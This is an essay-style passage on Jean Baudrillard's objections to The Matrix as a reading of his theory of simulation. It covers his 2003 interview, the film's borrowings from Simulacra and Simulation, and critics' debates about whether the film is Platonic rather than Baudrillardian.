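# Jean Baudrillard's rejection of The Matrix as a reading of his ideas

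## Baudrillard's idea of simulation and what the film took from it, 1981-1999

*The Matrix* is a science fiction film written and directed by Lana and Lilly Wachowski and released by Warner Bros. in 1999. Its hero, a computer hacker, discovers that the city he lives in is a computer program and that his body lies somewhere else. Early in the film he takes a copy of Jean Baudrillard's book *Simulacra and Simulation* from a shelf, and a later line of dialogue repeats a phrase from its first page. Baudrillard rejected the connection, telling Aude Lancelin of the French weekly *Le Nouvel Observateur* in June 2003 that the filmmakers had misread him. Critics have disagreed about how well the Wachowskis understood Baudrillard, and Dino Felluga and Andrew Gordon (2003) took opposite views in *Taking the Red Pill*, a collection of essays on the film.

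Baudrillard (1929–2007) was a French philosopher and cultural theorist who wrote about consumer goods, mass media and the signs that circulate in both. He published *Simulacra and Simulation* in French in 1981, and Sheila Faria Glaser's full English translation came out in 1994.

### Simulation

In everyday English, a simulation imitates something that exists independently of it, as a flight simulator imitates flying. In *Simulacra and Simulation*, Baudrillard (1981) used the word in nearly the opposite sense. He defined simulation as the use of models to produce "a real without origin or reality". The model, which may be a code, plan, formula or scenario, comes first and shapes the things people live among. There is no original to check those things against. A simulacrum is a copy or image, and in Baudrillard's later usage a copy that no longer depends on an original. The hyperreal is the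 resulting condition, in which people can no longer tell the real from its imitation.

Baudrillard begins with the example of illness. A person who pretends to be ill stays in bed and hopes that others believe it. The difference between sick and well remains, and a good doctor can detect it. A person who simulates an illness produces some of the symptoms, so the doctor can treat the patient neither as ill nor as healthy. Medicine treats symptoms as facts of nature, and it can no longer rely on them if they can be simulated. Simulation therefore goes further than hiding the truth, as pretending does, because it leaves no way to establish what the truth is.

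A later example shows that simulation has little to do with illusion. According to Baudrillard, some factories in East Germany gave unemployed people all the usual jobs but produced nothing. The staff placed orders, kept books and competed with other factories of the same kind. One of these firms failed and put its staff out of work a second time. Baudrillard insists that the factories were real, and the people in them were not in a dream from which they could wake. The factories troubled him because nothing in the daily work of a serious factory distinguished it from them.

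### Three orders and four phases

Baudrillard divided the history of copies into three orders of simulacra. The first is the counterfeit, which belongs to the age before industry and imitates an original, as a plaster angel or a forged signature does. The second is the industrial series, in which a factory makes ten thousand identical chairs and none is the original of the others. The third, the present order, is simulation, in which information and models govern what exists, and Baudrillard gives its aim as total control. Computers can also belong to the second order, where he placed the rebellious one in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* because it still has purposes and can revolt.

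A separate list in the book concerns the image and how it stands to reality. It has four phases, and a photograph in a holiday brochure can pass through all of them (the example is not Baudrillard's):

1. The image reflects a reality. The photograph shows a fishing village much as a visitor would find it.
2. The image distorts a reality. A retoucher removes the cement works behind the harbour. The village is still there, and anyone who travels to it can catch the lie.
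3. The image hides the absence of a reality. Fishing stopped years ago, and the hotel company pays men to mend nets on the quay and photographs them. The picture covers up the fact that there is no fishing village.
4. The image has no relation to any reality. The company composes its picture from whatever sold best in earlier brochures and then builds the next resort to match. Guests who compare the two find that they agree perfectly, since the place came from the picture.

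Baudrillard puts the decisive break between the retouched photograph, which implies that there is a truth to find, and the staged one, which hides the fact that there is none. His best-known example is Disneyland, which he argues looks imaginary so that visitors will believe Los Angeles and the rest of America are real. Writers on the film sometimes treat the orders and the phases as the same thing. Gordon, for example, lists the four phases as "four orders of simulation".

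### The map and the cave

The book opens with a story by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, "On Exactitude in Science". An empire's cartographers make a map so large that it covers the whole country. The empire declines, the map rots, and shreds of it survive in the deserts.

Baudrillard reverses the story. Today, he writes, the map comes before the territory and produces it. He calls this the "precession of simulacra", meaning that the simulacra come first. The brochure picture that dictates the next resort is a map of this kind. The territory now rots instead of the map, and scraps of the real lie in deserts that belong to us and no longer to the empire. He ends the paragraph with the phrase "The desert of the real itself." He then says that even the reversed story is unusable, because it still needs a difference between map and territory, and that difference has disappeared.

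In the allegory of the cave in Plato's *Republic*, illusion and reality are distinct, and a person can move from one to the other. Prisoners have been chained since childhood facing a wall. Behind them, people carry objects past a fire, casting shadows that the prisoners take for the whole of reality. One prisoner gets free, turns round, climbs into the daylight of the real world and in time can look at the sun.

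Baudrillard's simulation has no exit. Discussing the American science fiction writer Philip K. Dick, he calls it "without exteriority" (page 125 of the 1994 translation) and adds that we will no longer even pass through to the other side of the mirror. Earlier in the book, he discusses the iconoclasts who destroyed religious images. He argues that they could have lived with pictures that merely distorted a Platonic idea of God, but they feared that the pictures hid nothing and that God had never been more than his images.

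Baudrillard uses the painted caves at Lascaux as an example of simulation. The authorities closed the caves to preserve them, so visitors look at the original through a peephole and then walk around an exact replica built nearby. Baudrillard argues that the duplication has made both the original and the replica artificial.

In *Hypermodernism, Hyperreality, Posthumanism*, Alan Shapiro raises an obvious difficulty with this position by asking how anyone can speak of simulation if there is no place outside it from which to observe it. Baudrillard comes closest to an answer in his last chapter, "On Nihilism", where he gives up the claim to report the truth. He writes that the theorist is left with "theoretical violence, not truth".

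### The film of 1999

Thomas Anderson writes software for a large company by day and sells illegal programs at night under the name Neo. The city around him looks like an American city of 1999. Morpheus, whom the authorities hunt as a terrorist, offers him a blue pill that will return him to his life and a red pill that will show him what the Matrix is. Neo takes the red pill, touches a mirror that turns liquid under his hand, and wakes in a pod of fluid among countless other sleepers.

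Morpheus then explains that the year is about 2199. Humans built thinking machines, fought a war with them and blacked out the sky to cut off their solar power. The machines responded by breeding humans and drawing energy from their bodies, and they keep these people asleep and docile by feeding their brains a computer-generated world, the Matrix. Morpheus tells Neo this inside the Construct, the rebels' own loading program, where he shows him a burnt city on the earth's ruined surface and says, "Welcome to the desert of the real." Cypher, a member of the crew, betrays the others in return for a comfortable life back in the Matrix. Neo stays with the rebels, learns to break the program's rules, and at the end promises to show the people still in the Matrix what the machines have kept from them.

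The film's outside world, its way out and its guide who knows the way all belong to Plato's story of the cave. The machines want energy and have turned on their makers, so by Baudrillard's classification they are closer to the computer in *2001* than to simulation. The world they project is harder to classify, because it reproduces a 1999 that no longer exists anywhere and, as Felluga points out, the people plugged into it have only ever known the map.

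### The borrowings and the evidence for them

Neo answers the door to a client, then goes to his shelf and opens a hollow book where he keeps his disks. Its title, *Simulacra and Simulation*, is plainly legible. James Rovira (2005), in the *International Journal of Baudrillard Studies*, describes a close shot of the book open at the halfway point, with the first page of "On Nihilism" on the left and the cavity on the right. In the printed book, that chapter comes last. Gordon also noticed the misplacement, and adds that the prop is thicker than the real book.

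Rovira concludes that the directors placed the chapter there deliberately, as a pointer for viewers. That is plausible, though the shot doesn't show who chose the page or why. In the chapter, Baudrillard declares himself a nihilist. He argues that the nineteenth century destroyed appearances for the sake of meaning, that the twentieth destroyed meaning, and that the system now absorbs every attack on it into a general indifference. This argument is relevant to a film about rebels, but it fits poorly with their victory.

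Morpheus's welcome to "the desert of the real" is just as clearly borrowed from Baudrillard. The five words match two English translations of Baudrillard exactly, and the book itself appears on screen, so coincidence is not a serious possibility. But the meaning has changed. Morpheus is describing a landscape that he can point to and his crew can reach by ship, whereas Baudrillard is describing the condition of people who have not gone anywhere.

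The Wachowskis also named Baudrillard in a line of dialogue that they later cut. Felluga quotes it from page 38 of the shooting script, published by Newmarket Press in 2001, where Morpheus tells Neo that, "as in Baudrillard's vision", his "whole life has been spent inside the map, not the territory". Gordon quotes a shorter version from a draft, in which Neo has been "living inside Baudrillard's vision, inside the map, not the territory". The cut line is the best evidence that the Wachowskis had the book's opening pages in mind, and of how they read them. It implies that Neo could still leave the map for the territory, whereas Baudrillard abandons both ideas within a paragraph of introducing them.

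Keanu Reeves, who plays Neo, is the main source on what the actors read. Far Out, a British culture magazine, quotes him from the documentary *The Matrix Revisited*, where he recalls having to read three books before he could open the script. They were a book by Baudrillard, Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (a 1994 book on machines and social systems), and a work on evolutionary psychology. Reeves does not name the Baudrillard book. The magazine identifies it as *Simulacra and Simulation*, which is very likely correct because that book appears as a prop in the film.

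There is good evidence that Reeves was assigned the book, but less that the whole production was. Rovira writes that the directors required cast members to read it, citing *The New York Times* of 9 November 2001. In *The Desert of Meaning*, the blogger orbistertius looked into the popular claim that most of the principal cast and crew had to read it, and found a *Times* article that mentions only "some cast members".

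Christopher Probst interviewed the Wachowskis for *American Cinematographer* in April 1999. Lana Wachowski, then credited as Larry, told him that their main goal was "to make an intellectual action movie". They were tired of action films without ideas and wanted to put as many ideas as they could into theirs. They also discussed comic books, Hong Kong fight scenes and their trouble getting anyone in Hollywood to understand the script. Neither sibling named Baudrillard in the interview.

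Critics have inferred from the films how closely the Wachowskis meant to follow Baudrillard. Adam Bryx (2006), in a thesis at Lakehead University, finds it apparent from the trilogy that Baudrillard influenced the Wachowskis and that they set out to present their own vision of simulation. Rovira goes further and says that the films can be described as deliberate attempts to validate Baudrillard's theory. Wachowski's account of the premise to Probst does little to support that stronger claim. She said the film began with the idea that everything in our world is "a simulation created in a digital universe". This is simulation in the sense of a flight simulator, where a program imitates a world and runs on machines outside that world.

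## Baudrillard's objections, 2002-2005

Baudrillard said little about *The Matrix* in public for three years. In 2002 he exchanged emails with Brent Staples, an editorial writer at *The New York Times*, who reported his view that the film's borrowings from his work "stemmed mostly from misunderstandings". A contributor to *It´s true that Baudrillard HATED The Matrix?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, dates Staples's article to 24 May 2002 and identifies it as the source of the common belief that Baudrillard hated the film. The article is weak evidence for that belief. One blogger complained that month, in *Il n’y a aucune cuillere… just doesn’t have the same ring* (2002), that Staples had written more about his own opinions of Philip K. Dick and Hollywood than about Baudrillard's opinion of the film. The exchange shows that Baudrillard disowned the borrowings, but not what he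 thought the Wachowskis had misunderstood.

Baudrillard told Lancelin that the Wachowskis' staff contacted him several times after the first film, hoping to involve him in the sequels, but that this "wasn't really conceivable". In an April 2003 interview, he told the philosopher Paul Hegarty that the filmmakers had got in touch when they began shooting and wanted to set up a private showing and have him write something about the new film. He disliked being sought out as the expert on the virtual.

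Bryx says in the introduction to his thesis that the Wachowskis privately screened the sequels for Baudrillard, but the passage he quotes from the Hegarty interview mentions only a wish to arrange a showing. Baudrillard said nothing to Lancelin about a screening, and in April 2003 the third film was still seven months from release. Enric Plaza writes instead in *Matrix Repensat* that Baudrillard turned down a cameo in the film, but gives no source.

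### The interview of June 2003

Lancelin's interview appeared in *Le Nouvel Observateur* for 19–25 June 2003, about a month after the second film, *The Matrix Reloaded*, opened. Baudrillard gave it before the third film, *The Matrix Revolutions*, was released, and some of his remarks apply only to *Reloaded*. The English translation, by Gary Genosko and Bryx, came out in the *International Journal of Baudrillard Studies* in July 2004. Writers who date the interview by its translation make it look like a judgment on the finished trilogy.

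Baudrillard began by comparing the Wachowskis with the Simulationists, a group of New York artists who had approached him in the 1980s. They had mistaken "the hypothesis of the virtual for an irrefutable fact", he said, and turned it into something to look at. The published translation opens with the same complaint, quoted from his notebook *Cool Memories IV*: "The simulacrum hypothesis deserved better than to become a reality."

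Sylvère Lotringer (2005), introducing a collection of Baudrillard's writings on art, tells the New York story in more detail. Baudrillard's *Simulations* came out in English in 1983, and artists soon treated it as required reading. *Artforum*, the leading art magazine, put his name on its masthead. By 1987 young painters were using the book as a template for future work. The painter Peter Halley, whom the interview's translators single out in a note, connected hyperreality with his day-glo colours. Baudrillard rejected them all. On Lotringer's account, the word "simulation" did not name a thing, and Baudrillard replied that simulation "couldn't be represented or serve as a model for an artwork".

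Baudrillard told Lancelin that we can no longer discuss the virtual in categories that belong to the real, but the film's plot depends on those categories. To put simulation on screen, the Wachowskis had to give it a location, an owner and a power supply. The audience sees the sleepers in their pods from outside and can tell who is dreaming and who is awake.

In the same interview, Baudrillard named three films that he thought had dealt with the blurring of the real and the virtual: *The Truman Show*, *Minority Report* and David Lynch's *Mulholland Drive*, which he called a masterpiece. His objection to *The Matrix* therefore has to concern how the Wachowskis handled the subject, even though his reply to the painters, taken literally, would rule out any film about it.

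Baudrillard thought the film's arrangement was crude. The characters are either in the Matrix, which he calls "the digitized system of things", or radically outside it, as in Zion, the underground city where the free humans live. He would have liked to see what happens when the two worlds collide.

This is a little unfair to the story. The rebels cross between the worlds constantly, and anyone who dies in the Matrix also dies in the body. La Chance (2003) concludes in *La mythologie Matrix* that the rebels also rely on the Matrix for all their communication. In the short film and the video game released alongside *Reloaded*, the crew of one rebel ship discovers that the machines are drilling towards Zion, and can warn the others only by leaving a package in a post office inside the Matrix for another crew to collect. Still, none of this makes the worlds hard to tell apart, since both the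 crew and the audience know which world the crew members are in when they post the package.

### Plato and radical illusion

Baudrillard's central objection is that in the film "the new problem posed by simulation is confused with its classical, Platonic treatment". He calls this a serious flaw. Genosko and Bryx translate his description of it as the "most embarrassing part" of the film, while another English version has "real nuisance". The French adjective *gênant*, which can mean embarrassing or troublesome, would account for both. The difference affects his tone more than his argument, since "embarrassing" sounds like contempt for the filmmakers and "nuisance" like irritation at a mistake.

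The Platonic problem is that of Plato's cave, where a false appearance hides a true world that a freed prisoner could reach. Baudrillard contrasts it with what he calls the radical illusion of the world. He means that the world is elusive in itself, not that someone is deceiving us, and that there is no truer world behind it. He says all great cultures have faced this illusion and dealt with it through art and symbols. A ritual or a tragedy gives people a way to live with the illusion without claiming to remove it.

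Part of the background to Baudrillard's objections is his idea of symbolic exchange, meaning direct and reciprocal relations such as gift and ritual. William Merrin, in *The horizon of a programmed reality*, argues that Baudrillard spent his whole career defending such relations against a society that turns them into signs for people to consume. For example, a festival binds its participants, whereas a broadcast of the festival gives viewers a safe version and requires nothing in return. Herranz Andújar (2026), in *Ontología sacrificial y teoría de la ilusión*, goes further and rebuilds Baudrillard's philosophy around a doctrine of illusion.

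Baudrillard told Lancelin that modern societies have found another way to bear the world's elusiveness, by replacing the real with a simulated real, a virtual universe "from which everything dangerous and negative has been expelled". On this account, simulation is a cure for illusion because it supplies a world that is fully visible, explained and under control, but he thinks this cure is worse than the illusion. Morpheus, by contrast, thinks the computer-generated city is the illusion and contact with reality is the cure, so he offers Neo more reality, which Baudrillard thinks we already have too much of.

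One speech in the first film comes close to Baudrillard's point. Agent Smith, a program that polices the Matrix, tells the captured Morpheus that the machines first built a perfect world without suffering. The people inside it would not accept it, and whole "crops" of them died. That first Matrix resembles the universe without danger that Baudrillard describes, and it fails much as he says systems do when they approach perfection. But the machines solved the problem by programming a more ordinary world, and the story moves on.

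### The Matrix and the four phases of the image

Baudrillard did not apply his own four phases of the image to the film, but they can be used to check the Platonic charge. The image is the city of 1999 that the machines show the sleepers. It hides a ruined earth and the bodies in their pods, which the machines need and must keep docile. These things exist, and Neo sees them when he wakes. The Matrix therefore belongs to the second phase, in which an image distorts a reality, like the retouched photograph that left the cement works out of the fishing village.

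Gordon, in a passage that Bryx quotes, places the Matrix in the fourth phase, where the image has no relation to any reality. The argument is that Neo's everyday world is totally false and has no relation to the earth of 2199. But a false picture is related to whatever it conceals. In the fourth phase, nobody can show that the picture is false, because the place has been built to match it. The resort was built from the brochure in this way, but nothing on the ruined earth was built to match the Matrix.

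The phases describe how an image relates to reality, whatever its viewers know. A better argument for the fourth phase, that the sleepers have never seen anything to compare the city with, therefore doesn't show that the city belongs there. Plato's prisoners have never seen anything but shadows either, yet objects cast those shadows.

The illness example in *Simulacra and Simulation* shows the same difference. The doctor cannot tell whether the simulator is ill because the symptoms are present, and the French text calls them "true", with quotation marks around *vrais*. Cypher, the traitor in Morpheus's crew, can tell that his dinner in the Matrix is simulated. He says he knows the steak does not exist, and he enjoys it anyway.

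*Reloaded* briefly allows another reading. La Chance suggests that Zion may itself be a creation of the Matrix, a second program nested in the first to keep dissidents occupied. The obvious falseness of the Matrix would then persuade the rebels that everything else was real, just as Baudrillard says Disneyland makes Los Angeles seem real. That would be the third phase, in which an image hides the absence of a reality. But in the third film Zion is still a physical city under physical attack. The second phase therefore fits the finished story best, and Baudrillard was right to call the Wachowskis' treatment of the problem Platonic.

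### A film that the Matrix could have made

His next objection, which does not depend on Plato, is that *The Matrix* is part of the virtual universe it depicts. It is, he says, a film such as "the matrix would have been able to produce" about itself. He means that digital effects make every dream and utopia fully visible, leaving nothing to the imagination. He returns to the point with a phrase from the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, "the medium is the message", meaning that a medium changes people more through its form than through its content. On this view, the message of *The Matrix* is its own spread around the world. Five months later Warner Bros. planned to open the third film in 65 countries at the same time.

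Baudrillard had argued this way for decades. Merrin traces Baudrillard's interest in McLuhan to a 1967 book review and gives *Holocaust*, NBC's four-part 1978 drama about the Nazi genocide, as an example of the method. The makers said the series would raise public awareness, but Baudrillard answered that television was replacing the memory of the event with a few evenings of emotion, after which viewers could forget it with a good conscience. That criticism didn't depend on mistakes in the script, and neither does his objection to *The Matrix*. The objection is therefore no evidence that the Wachowskis misread him, since they could have understood the whole book and still made a film that Warner Bros. sold everywhere.

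Baudrillard's complaint about irony is narrower. He found no glimmer of it in *Reloaded* that would let viewers turn "this gigantic special effect on its head". He also thought the film lacked what the French critic Roland Barthes called the *punctum*, a detail in a photograph that strikes the viewer without having been put there to do so. A film made largely on computers has few such accidents, because somebody has to decide on everything in the frame. Here Baudrillard is reviewing the film more than defending his theory, and a viewer who finds *Reloaded* funny could reasonably disagree with him.

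Lancelin then suggested that American hits, from *The Matrix* to Madonna's new album, were now packaged as criticism of the system that promoted them. Baudrillard agreed and said this made the times oppressive. In his view, the system builds false opposition into its products, as manufacturers build in obsolescence, and absorbs real alternatives before they can do any damage.

In 1996 Baudrillard published "The Conspiracy of Art", a newspaper column that called contemporary art null. According to Lotringer, the art world responded by flooding him with invitations to take part in events, lectures and catalogues. The Wachowskis' offer was similar, since it would have put a critic of the image industry to work on an expensive film production.

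Baudrillard denied that his argument ended in despair, because he believed that a system nearing perfection turns against itself, which he called reversibility. He told Lancelin that the closer a system comes to perfection, the closer it comes to "the total accident". He cited the attacks of 11 September 2001, and described terrorism as a metaphor for Western power turning almost suicidally on itself, not as an alternative power. He ended by saying that the system, the virtual and the matrix would perhaps all return to the dustbin of history, because reversibility, challenge and seduction cannot be destroyed.

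Reversibility is hard to test because Baudrillard gives no measure of a system's perfection and no time limit for its collapse, and almost any disaster can later count as evidence for the idea. But it does show what he would have wanted from a story about the end of the Matrix. Neo attacks the system from a base outside it. In *Reloaded*, Agent Smith, who was meant to protect the system, is freed from his duties and becomes a danger to it by copying himself without limit. This is closer to reversibility than anything Neo does, but Baudrillard did not mention it.

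### The Architect and *The Truman Show*

Near the end of *Reloaded*, Neo meets the Architect, the program that designed the Matrix, whom Baudrillard calls a "pseudo-Freud". The Architect explains that the Matrix is now in its sixth version. Every version produces an anomaly, a person with Neo's powers, and the machines have learned to plan for him. Zion and its prophecy of a saviour are part of the plan. The machines let the city grow, destroy it, and have the saviour return to the system's source so that the Matrix can start again. The Architect shows Neo two doors. One leads to the source and the rebuilding of Zion. Neo chooses the other, which leads back to Trinity, the woman he loves, and, according to the Architect, to the extinction of humanity.

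Baudrillard had just faulted the film for giving its characters an outside, which the scene with the Architect appears to take away. He told Lancelin that the Architect "puts it well" and summed up the result as a total virtual circuit with no exterior. He then added, laughing, that he was in theoretical disagreement here too, although he had called simulation "without exteriority" in *Simulacra and Simulation*.

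Baudrillard was most likely rejecting the Architect's confidence. The Architect says that he could not eliminate the anomaly but that it remains within "a measure of control". A system that could absorb its own accidents forever would be perfect and stable, and under Baudrillard's principle of reversibility, no system can be both. On this reading, Baudrillard holds that critics cannot stand outside the system and that it will fail from within. These claims are compatible, and he makes both in the interview's final answer.

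His next sentence is some evidence against this reading, because it is about something else. In the published translation, the film "paints the picture of a monopolistic superpower" of the kind that exists today, and then helps to spread it. Bryx, one of the two translators, words the sentence differently in his thesis, where the film presents "a monopolistically total force of the current situation". The first version brings the United States to mind, since the remark came three months after the invasion of Iraq, while the second could describe any power that leaves no room for others. In both, Baudrillard moves from the plot to the film's place in the world, and Bryx sees this shift as the substance of the disagreement. The laughter suggests that Baudrillard also found it funny to be disputing his own thesis with a character in a film.

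His praise for *The Truman Show* causes the other difficulty. Peter Weir's 1998 film is about a man who has lived since birth in a huge television studio, surrounded by actors, while the world watches. At the end he finds a door in the painted sky and walks out, which is as Platonic as anything in *The Matrix*.

One argument for Baudrillard preferring *The Truman Show* is that Truman's town physically exists. He eats real food there and has a real job, and although his wife is an actress under contract to the producer, the marriage still fills his days. The town is less like a dream than like the East German factories that produced nothing. People outside also arrange their evenings around the programme, so it is not obvious that Truman walks into a less artificial world.

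The other two films, *Minority Report* and *Mulholland Drive*, fit his ideas better. In *Minority Report* the police arrest people for murders that have only been predicted, so the model comes before the event, as the map comes before the territory. In *Mulholland Drive* Lynch never settles which parts are dreamed. Baudrillard said only that the arrangement in *The Matrix* was cruder than theirs. He did not claim that they had solved the problem. He was also careless about chronology when he described *The Matrix* as mainly a synthesis of these films. The first *Matrix* film came out in 1999, before *Mulholland Drive* (2001) and *Minority Report* (2002), so it could not have borrowed from either.

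By 2005 Lotringer, a member of Baudrillard's own circle, was joking about the connection. He mentions the book's appearance on screen just after mentioning the artists' installations that had quoted it, and adds in brackets that "Baudrillard is Neo". He also remarks that Baudrillard might as well have given the New York painters what they wanted, since the result would have been the same. Similarly, Baudrillard refused to work on the Matrix sequels, but the films made him better known than ever.

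## Critics who tested the film against the book, 2003-2006

Some critics had made Baudrillard's main objection before he spoke to Lancelin. In 2002 the philosopher David Weberman argued that *The Matrix* goes back to Plato's and Descartes's problem of how to tell reality from illusion. Bryx finds the argument convincing, though he thinks Weberman defines simulation wrongly.

Glen Yeffeth, who edited *Taking the Red Pill*, printed Felluga's and Gordon's essays as two parts under one title, "The Matrix: Paradigm of Postmodernism or Intellectual Poseur?" The book came out before the interview, so neither man was responding to it, although Staples had reported Baudrillard's disapproval the year before.

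### Felluga's allegory and Gordon's reply

Felluga builds his case on Baudrillard's map fable, which he applies to present-day society, and on Morpheus's echo of it. Morpheus tells Neo he can see the Matrix whenever he looks out of the window or turns on the television. Felluga, who is more interested in the audience than in Neo, thinks this describes the viewers, who are "already living in a 'reality' generated by codes and models".

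Felluga also doubts that the rebels have escaped. They cannot rule out that "a yet more sophisticated matrix" is generating their rebellion, and they depend on computers as much as the people still inside the Matrix do. He wrote this before *Reloaded* led audiences to suspect the same thing.

Gordon replied that a doubtful real world would only confuse viewers, "to no real purpose". He saw a strict division between the dream city of 1999 and the ruined earth of 2199. He also thought the film offers a solution to simulation, whereas Baudrillard believed there was none. Gordon judged the film by the Wachowskis' aim of making an intellectual action movie and called it a flawed attempt, in which spectacle sometimes overrides or contradicts the ideas. He left open whether the Wachowskis had misunderstood Baudrillard or simplified him on purpose. He had no great reverence for Baudrillard either,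 and advised readers to take Baudrillard's claims as exaggerations, like George Orwell's.

Gordon independently made the same complaint about the two worlds that Baudrillard later made to Lancelin. Felluga's allegorical reading only partly avoids it. If the Matrix stands for a society of models, Neo's waking in the pod should also stand for something, but Felluga doesn't say what. Making the world outside the Matrix a second simulation would solve the problem, but the Wachowskis did not take the story that way.

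In *Evil Demons, Saviors, and Simulacra in The Matrix*, Mann and Hochenedel find Baudrillard's ideas in a different character, Cypher. They argue from the first film and a 1996 draft of the script rather than from the interview. In the draft, Cypher tells Trinity that the war ended long ago and the humans lost. He calls Zion a delusion and says the Matrix is more real than the ship, because on the ship he only pulls a plug, while in the Matrix she watches a man die. Mann and Hochenedel call his view "quite Baudrillardesque" and think it is probably the Wachowskis' own.

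They are persuasive about Cypher's motives, since he takes orders on the ship and lives badly there. But the Wachowskis have another crewman kill him soon after this speech, and Neo goes on to win. Cypher's claim that one place is more real than the other also assumes that the two are separate.

### Bryx on the Construct and the Architect

Bryx knew the interview unusually well because he and Genosko, his master's thesis supervisor, had translated it. He begins the first chapter of his thesis with the science fiction writer Joe Haldeman's taunt that Neo's hollow book would be "fueling easy masters' theses for a decade or so".

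Bryx responds directly to the interview and accepts Baudrillard's objection that the film keeps a real world outside the simulated one. But Baudrillard then turned to the film's marketing without settling how to describe its story. Bryx argues that most of the story belongs to the earlier orders of simulacra, the counterfeit and the industrial series.

Bryx thinks Felluga and Gordon missed this because they took the word "simulation" out of Baudrillard's work and used it as a name for postmodern life, although Baudrillard refused to be associated with postmodernism. Gordon, for example, says that Baudrillard began by criticising television advertising and theme parks. Bryx points instead to Baudrillard's first book, *The System of Objects* (1968). It discusses gadgets and car tail fins, which add weight while making the car look like a rocket. This corrects Gordon's history of Baudrillard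 but does not answer his criticism of the film.

The Construct scene, where Morpheus shows Neo the burnt city, matters more. Felluga treats it as Baudrillard's map fable on screen. Bryx objects that Morpheus is using a program to picture a place that exists. Whether the picture is faithful or counterfeit, there is a truth it can get right or wrong, and simulation in Baudrillard's sense would remove that truth.

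Melanie Chan (2008), in the *International Journal of Baudrillard Studies*, points out that Neo sees this "real" city on a television set inside a computer program. This supports Felluga's argument a little, but Neo has already woken in his pod by then, so the television is not his only evidence of the real world.

Bryx makes the same objection to the map fable, arguing that cartographers who try to draw a perfect map assume there is a territory to represent accurately. This is true of Borges's story, but Felluga was using Baudrillard's reversal of it, in which the map comes first. Bryx concedes that Felluga sums up the reversal accurately. Bryx's objection works much better against the scene than against the fable.

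The Architect's six successive versions of the Matrix remind Bryx of a factory making the same product repeatedly. Bryx argues that full simulation would leave Neo nothing to choose, because the code would have determined every outcome in advance. Yet the Architect has to argue with Neo, and fails to persuade him even after warning that everyone will die.

Bryx's summary of Baudrillard raises a problem for this argument. Baudrillard cited referendums as a perfect form of simulation. People choose in a referendum, but whoever writes the question has already limited their answers. The Architect's two doors look much like a ballot paper, and Rovira sees the choices in *Reloaded* as part of the mechanism of control. But the outcome supports Bryx's argument, since Neo's choice leads to a truce that the Architect had not planned.

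Bryx finds true simulation in one early scene, where Agent Smith questions Neo with a file in front of him. Neo is guilty of almost every computer crime there is, but the agents bring him in only because Morpheus has contacted him. Bryx borrows the sociologist William Bogard's idea of surveillance that catches offenders before they offend. The file is a poor example of this, because it records what Neo has already done. Bryx is more convincing when he says that Neo's obedience by day and his crimes by night are equivalent for the system, which can absorb both.

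He concludes that the trilogy entangles the orders of simulacra, as Baudrillard said Disneyland does. He places most of the trilogy at the far edge of the industrial series, with brief moments of simulation.

### Opposition without an exit

Bryx complains that Gordon calls Baudrillard hopeless without mentioning symbolic exchange. The idea goes back to the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who studied societies in which a gift obliges the recipient to give back something greater or lose rank. The French writer Georges Bataille built on Mauss and stressed waste and sacrifice. His model was the sun, which gives energy and gets none in return.

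Baudrillard took from them the idea that a gift can be an attack. A system devoted to profit and accumulation has no place for pure loss, so an act of destruction challenges it to respond in kind. He wrote of the attacks of 11 September 2001 as though the twin towers had answered the hijackers' suicide with their own, but he was not explaining what caused the collapse.

Bryx admits that such acts interrupt a system only briefly and that nobody can build a revolution out of them. Gordon was therefore wrong to say that Baudrillard left no room for opposition, but his contrast with the film still holds. At the end of the trilogy the machines agree to release anyone who rejects the Matrix, but Baudrillard offers no such release.

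Part of the difficulty in comparing the films with Baudrillard's ideas is knowing which of his works the Wachowskis used. Rovira finds only *Simulacra and Simulation* behind the trilogy, and calls the films a "snapshot" of Baudrillard rather than an engagement with his thought over time. He began his article as a short essay in 1999, so his basic view predates the interview, which he worked into the later version.

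Chan compares the films with Baudrillard's later books. In *The Vital Illusion* (2000), Baudrillard writes that the simulation of reality is still incomplete, and that systems will very probably be undone "by their own systematicity". Chan thinks the anomalies in the sequels fit this idea well. The Wachowskis could also have found it in the earlier "On Nihilism", the chapter visible in Neo's hollow book. Rovira quotes a sentence from that chapter in which Baudrillard says that the more a system dominates, the more its smallest reversal strikes the imagination.

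Merrin defends Baudrillard but sees a weakness in his idea of symbolic exchange. In Baudrillard's work it serves as an external reality and a more human way of living, which Merrin calls "difficult to defend and philosophically anachronistic". If Merrin is right, Baudrillard criticised the Wachowskis for giving their heroes an external reality while relying on one himself. His is harder to reach, though, because nobody can move there as Neo moves to Zion.

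### Agent Smith's copies

By the end of the trilogy, Agent Smith has turned everyone in the Matrix into a copy of himself. Bryx explains the copies using the ideas of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who meant something different by "simulacrum" than Baudrillard did.

Deleuze and Baudrillard both start from Plato, who judged copies by how closely they resembled a perfect model, or Idea. A sophist uses a true philosopher's skills to seek money or fame instead of the good, and so is a simulacrum of the philosopher. For Baudrillard, a code has replaced Plato's model and produces endless slight variations on the same thing. Deleuze gives up the model altogether. His simulacrum has its own power to become something new, so it isn't a bad copy of anything, and each repetition produces a difference.

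Bryx first applies this idea to the Architect's wall of screens, where many Neos shout, laugh and make rude gestures before the real Neo calmly replies. He concludes that the Neos on the screens are not simulacra in Deleuze's sense, because they show things Neo might have done and make sense only by comparison with what he does.

Bryx thinks the Smiths do qualify. After Neo destroyed him in the first film, Smith was supposed to return to the machines' mainframe but felt compelled to disobey. Bryx argues that each copy now acts for itself, attacking Neo from its own angle with its own tactics and expression.

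This is the least convincing part of the thesis. The Smiths stand in different places because a hundred people in one fight have to, but they have the same face, suit and aim, and they divide a single speech about purpose among themselves. Rovira reads the copying the opposite way, as a threat to turn humans and machines into one "I" with one will. This reading is closer to Baudrillard's endless sameness than to anything in Deleuze.

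Bryx ends without settling on one theory of the trilogy. He thinks Deleuze explains Smith best, but he also considers two explanations from Baudrillard. One is the "fractal", which some readers count as a fourth order of simulacra, where things multiply like viruses and their value becomes arbitrary, but Smith seems too purposeful to fit it. Bryx thinks the other, symbolic exchange, is more promising because Smith's destruction is pure waste and turns the system against itself. He leaves the question of whether symbolic exchange is compatible with Deleuze's simulacrum for a future project.

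Symbolic exchange suits Smith better than Deleuze's ideas do, because Smith guarded the system before he became its enemy. Neo's death fits symbolic exchange less well than it at first seems to. The machines repay his sacrifice with peace, but he agreed the terms with them beforehand, so it is closer to a trade than a gift.

### Willing participants

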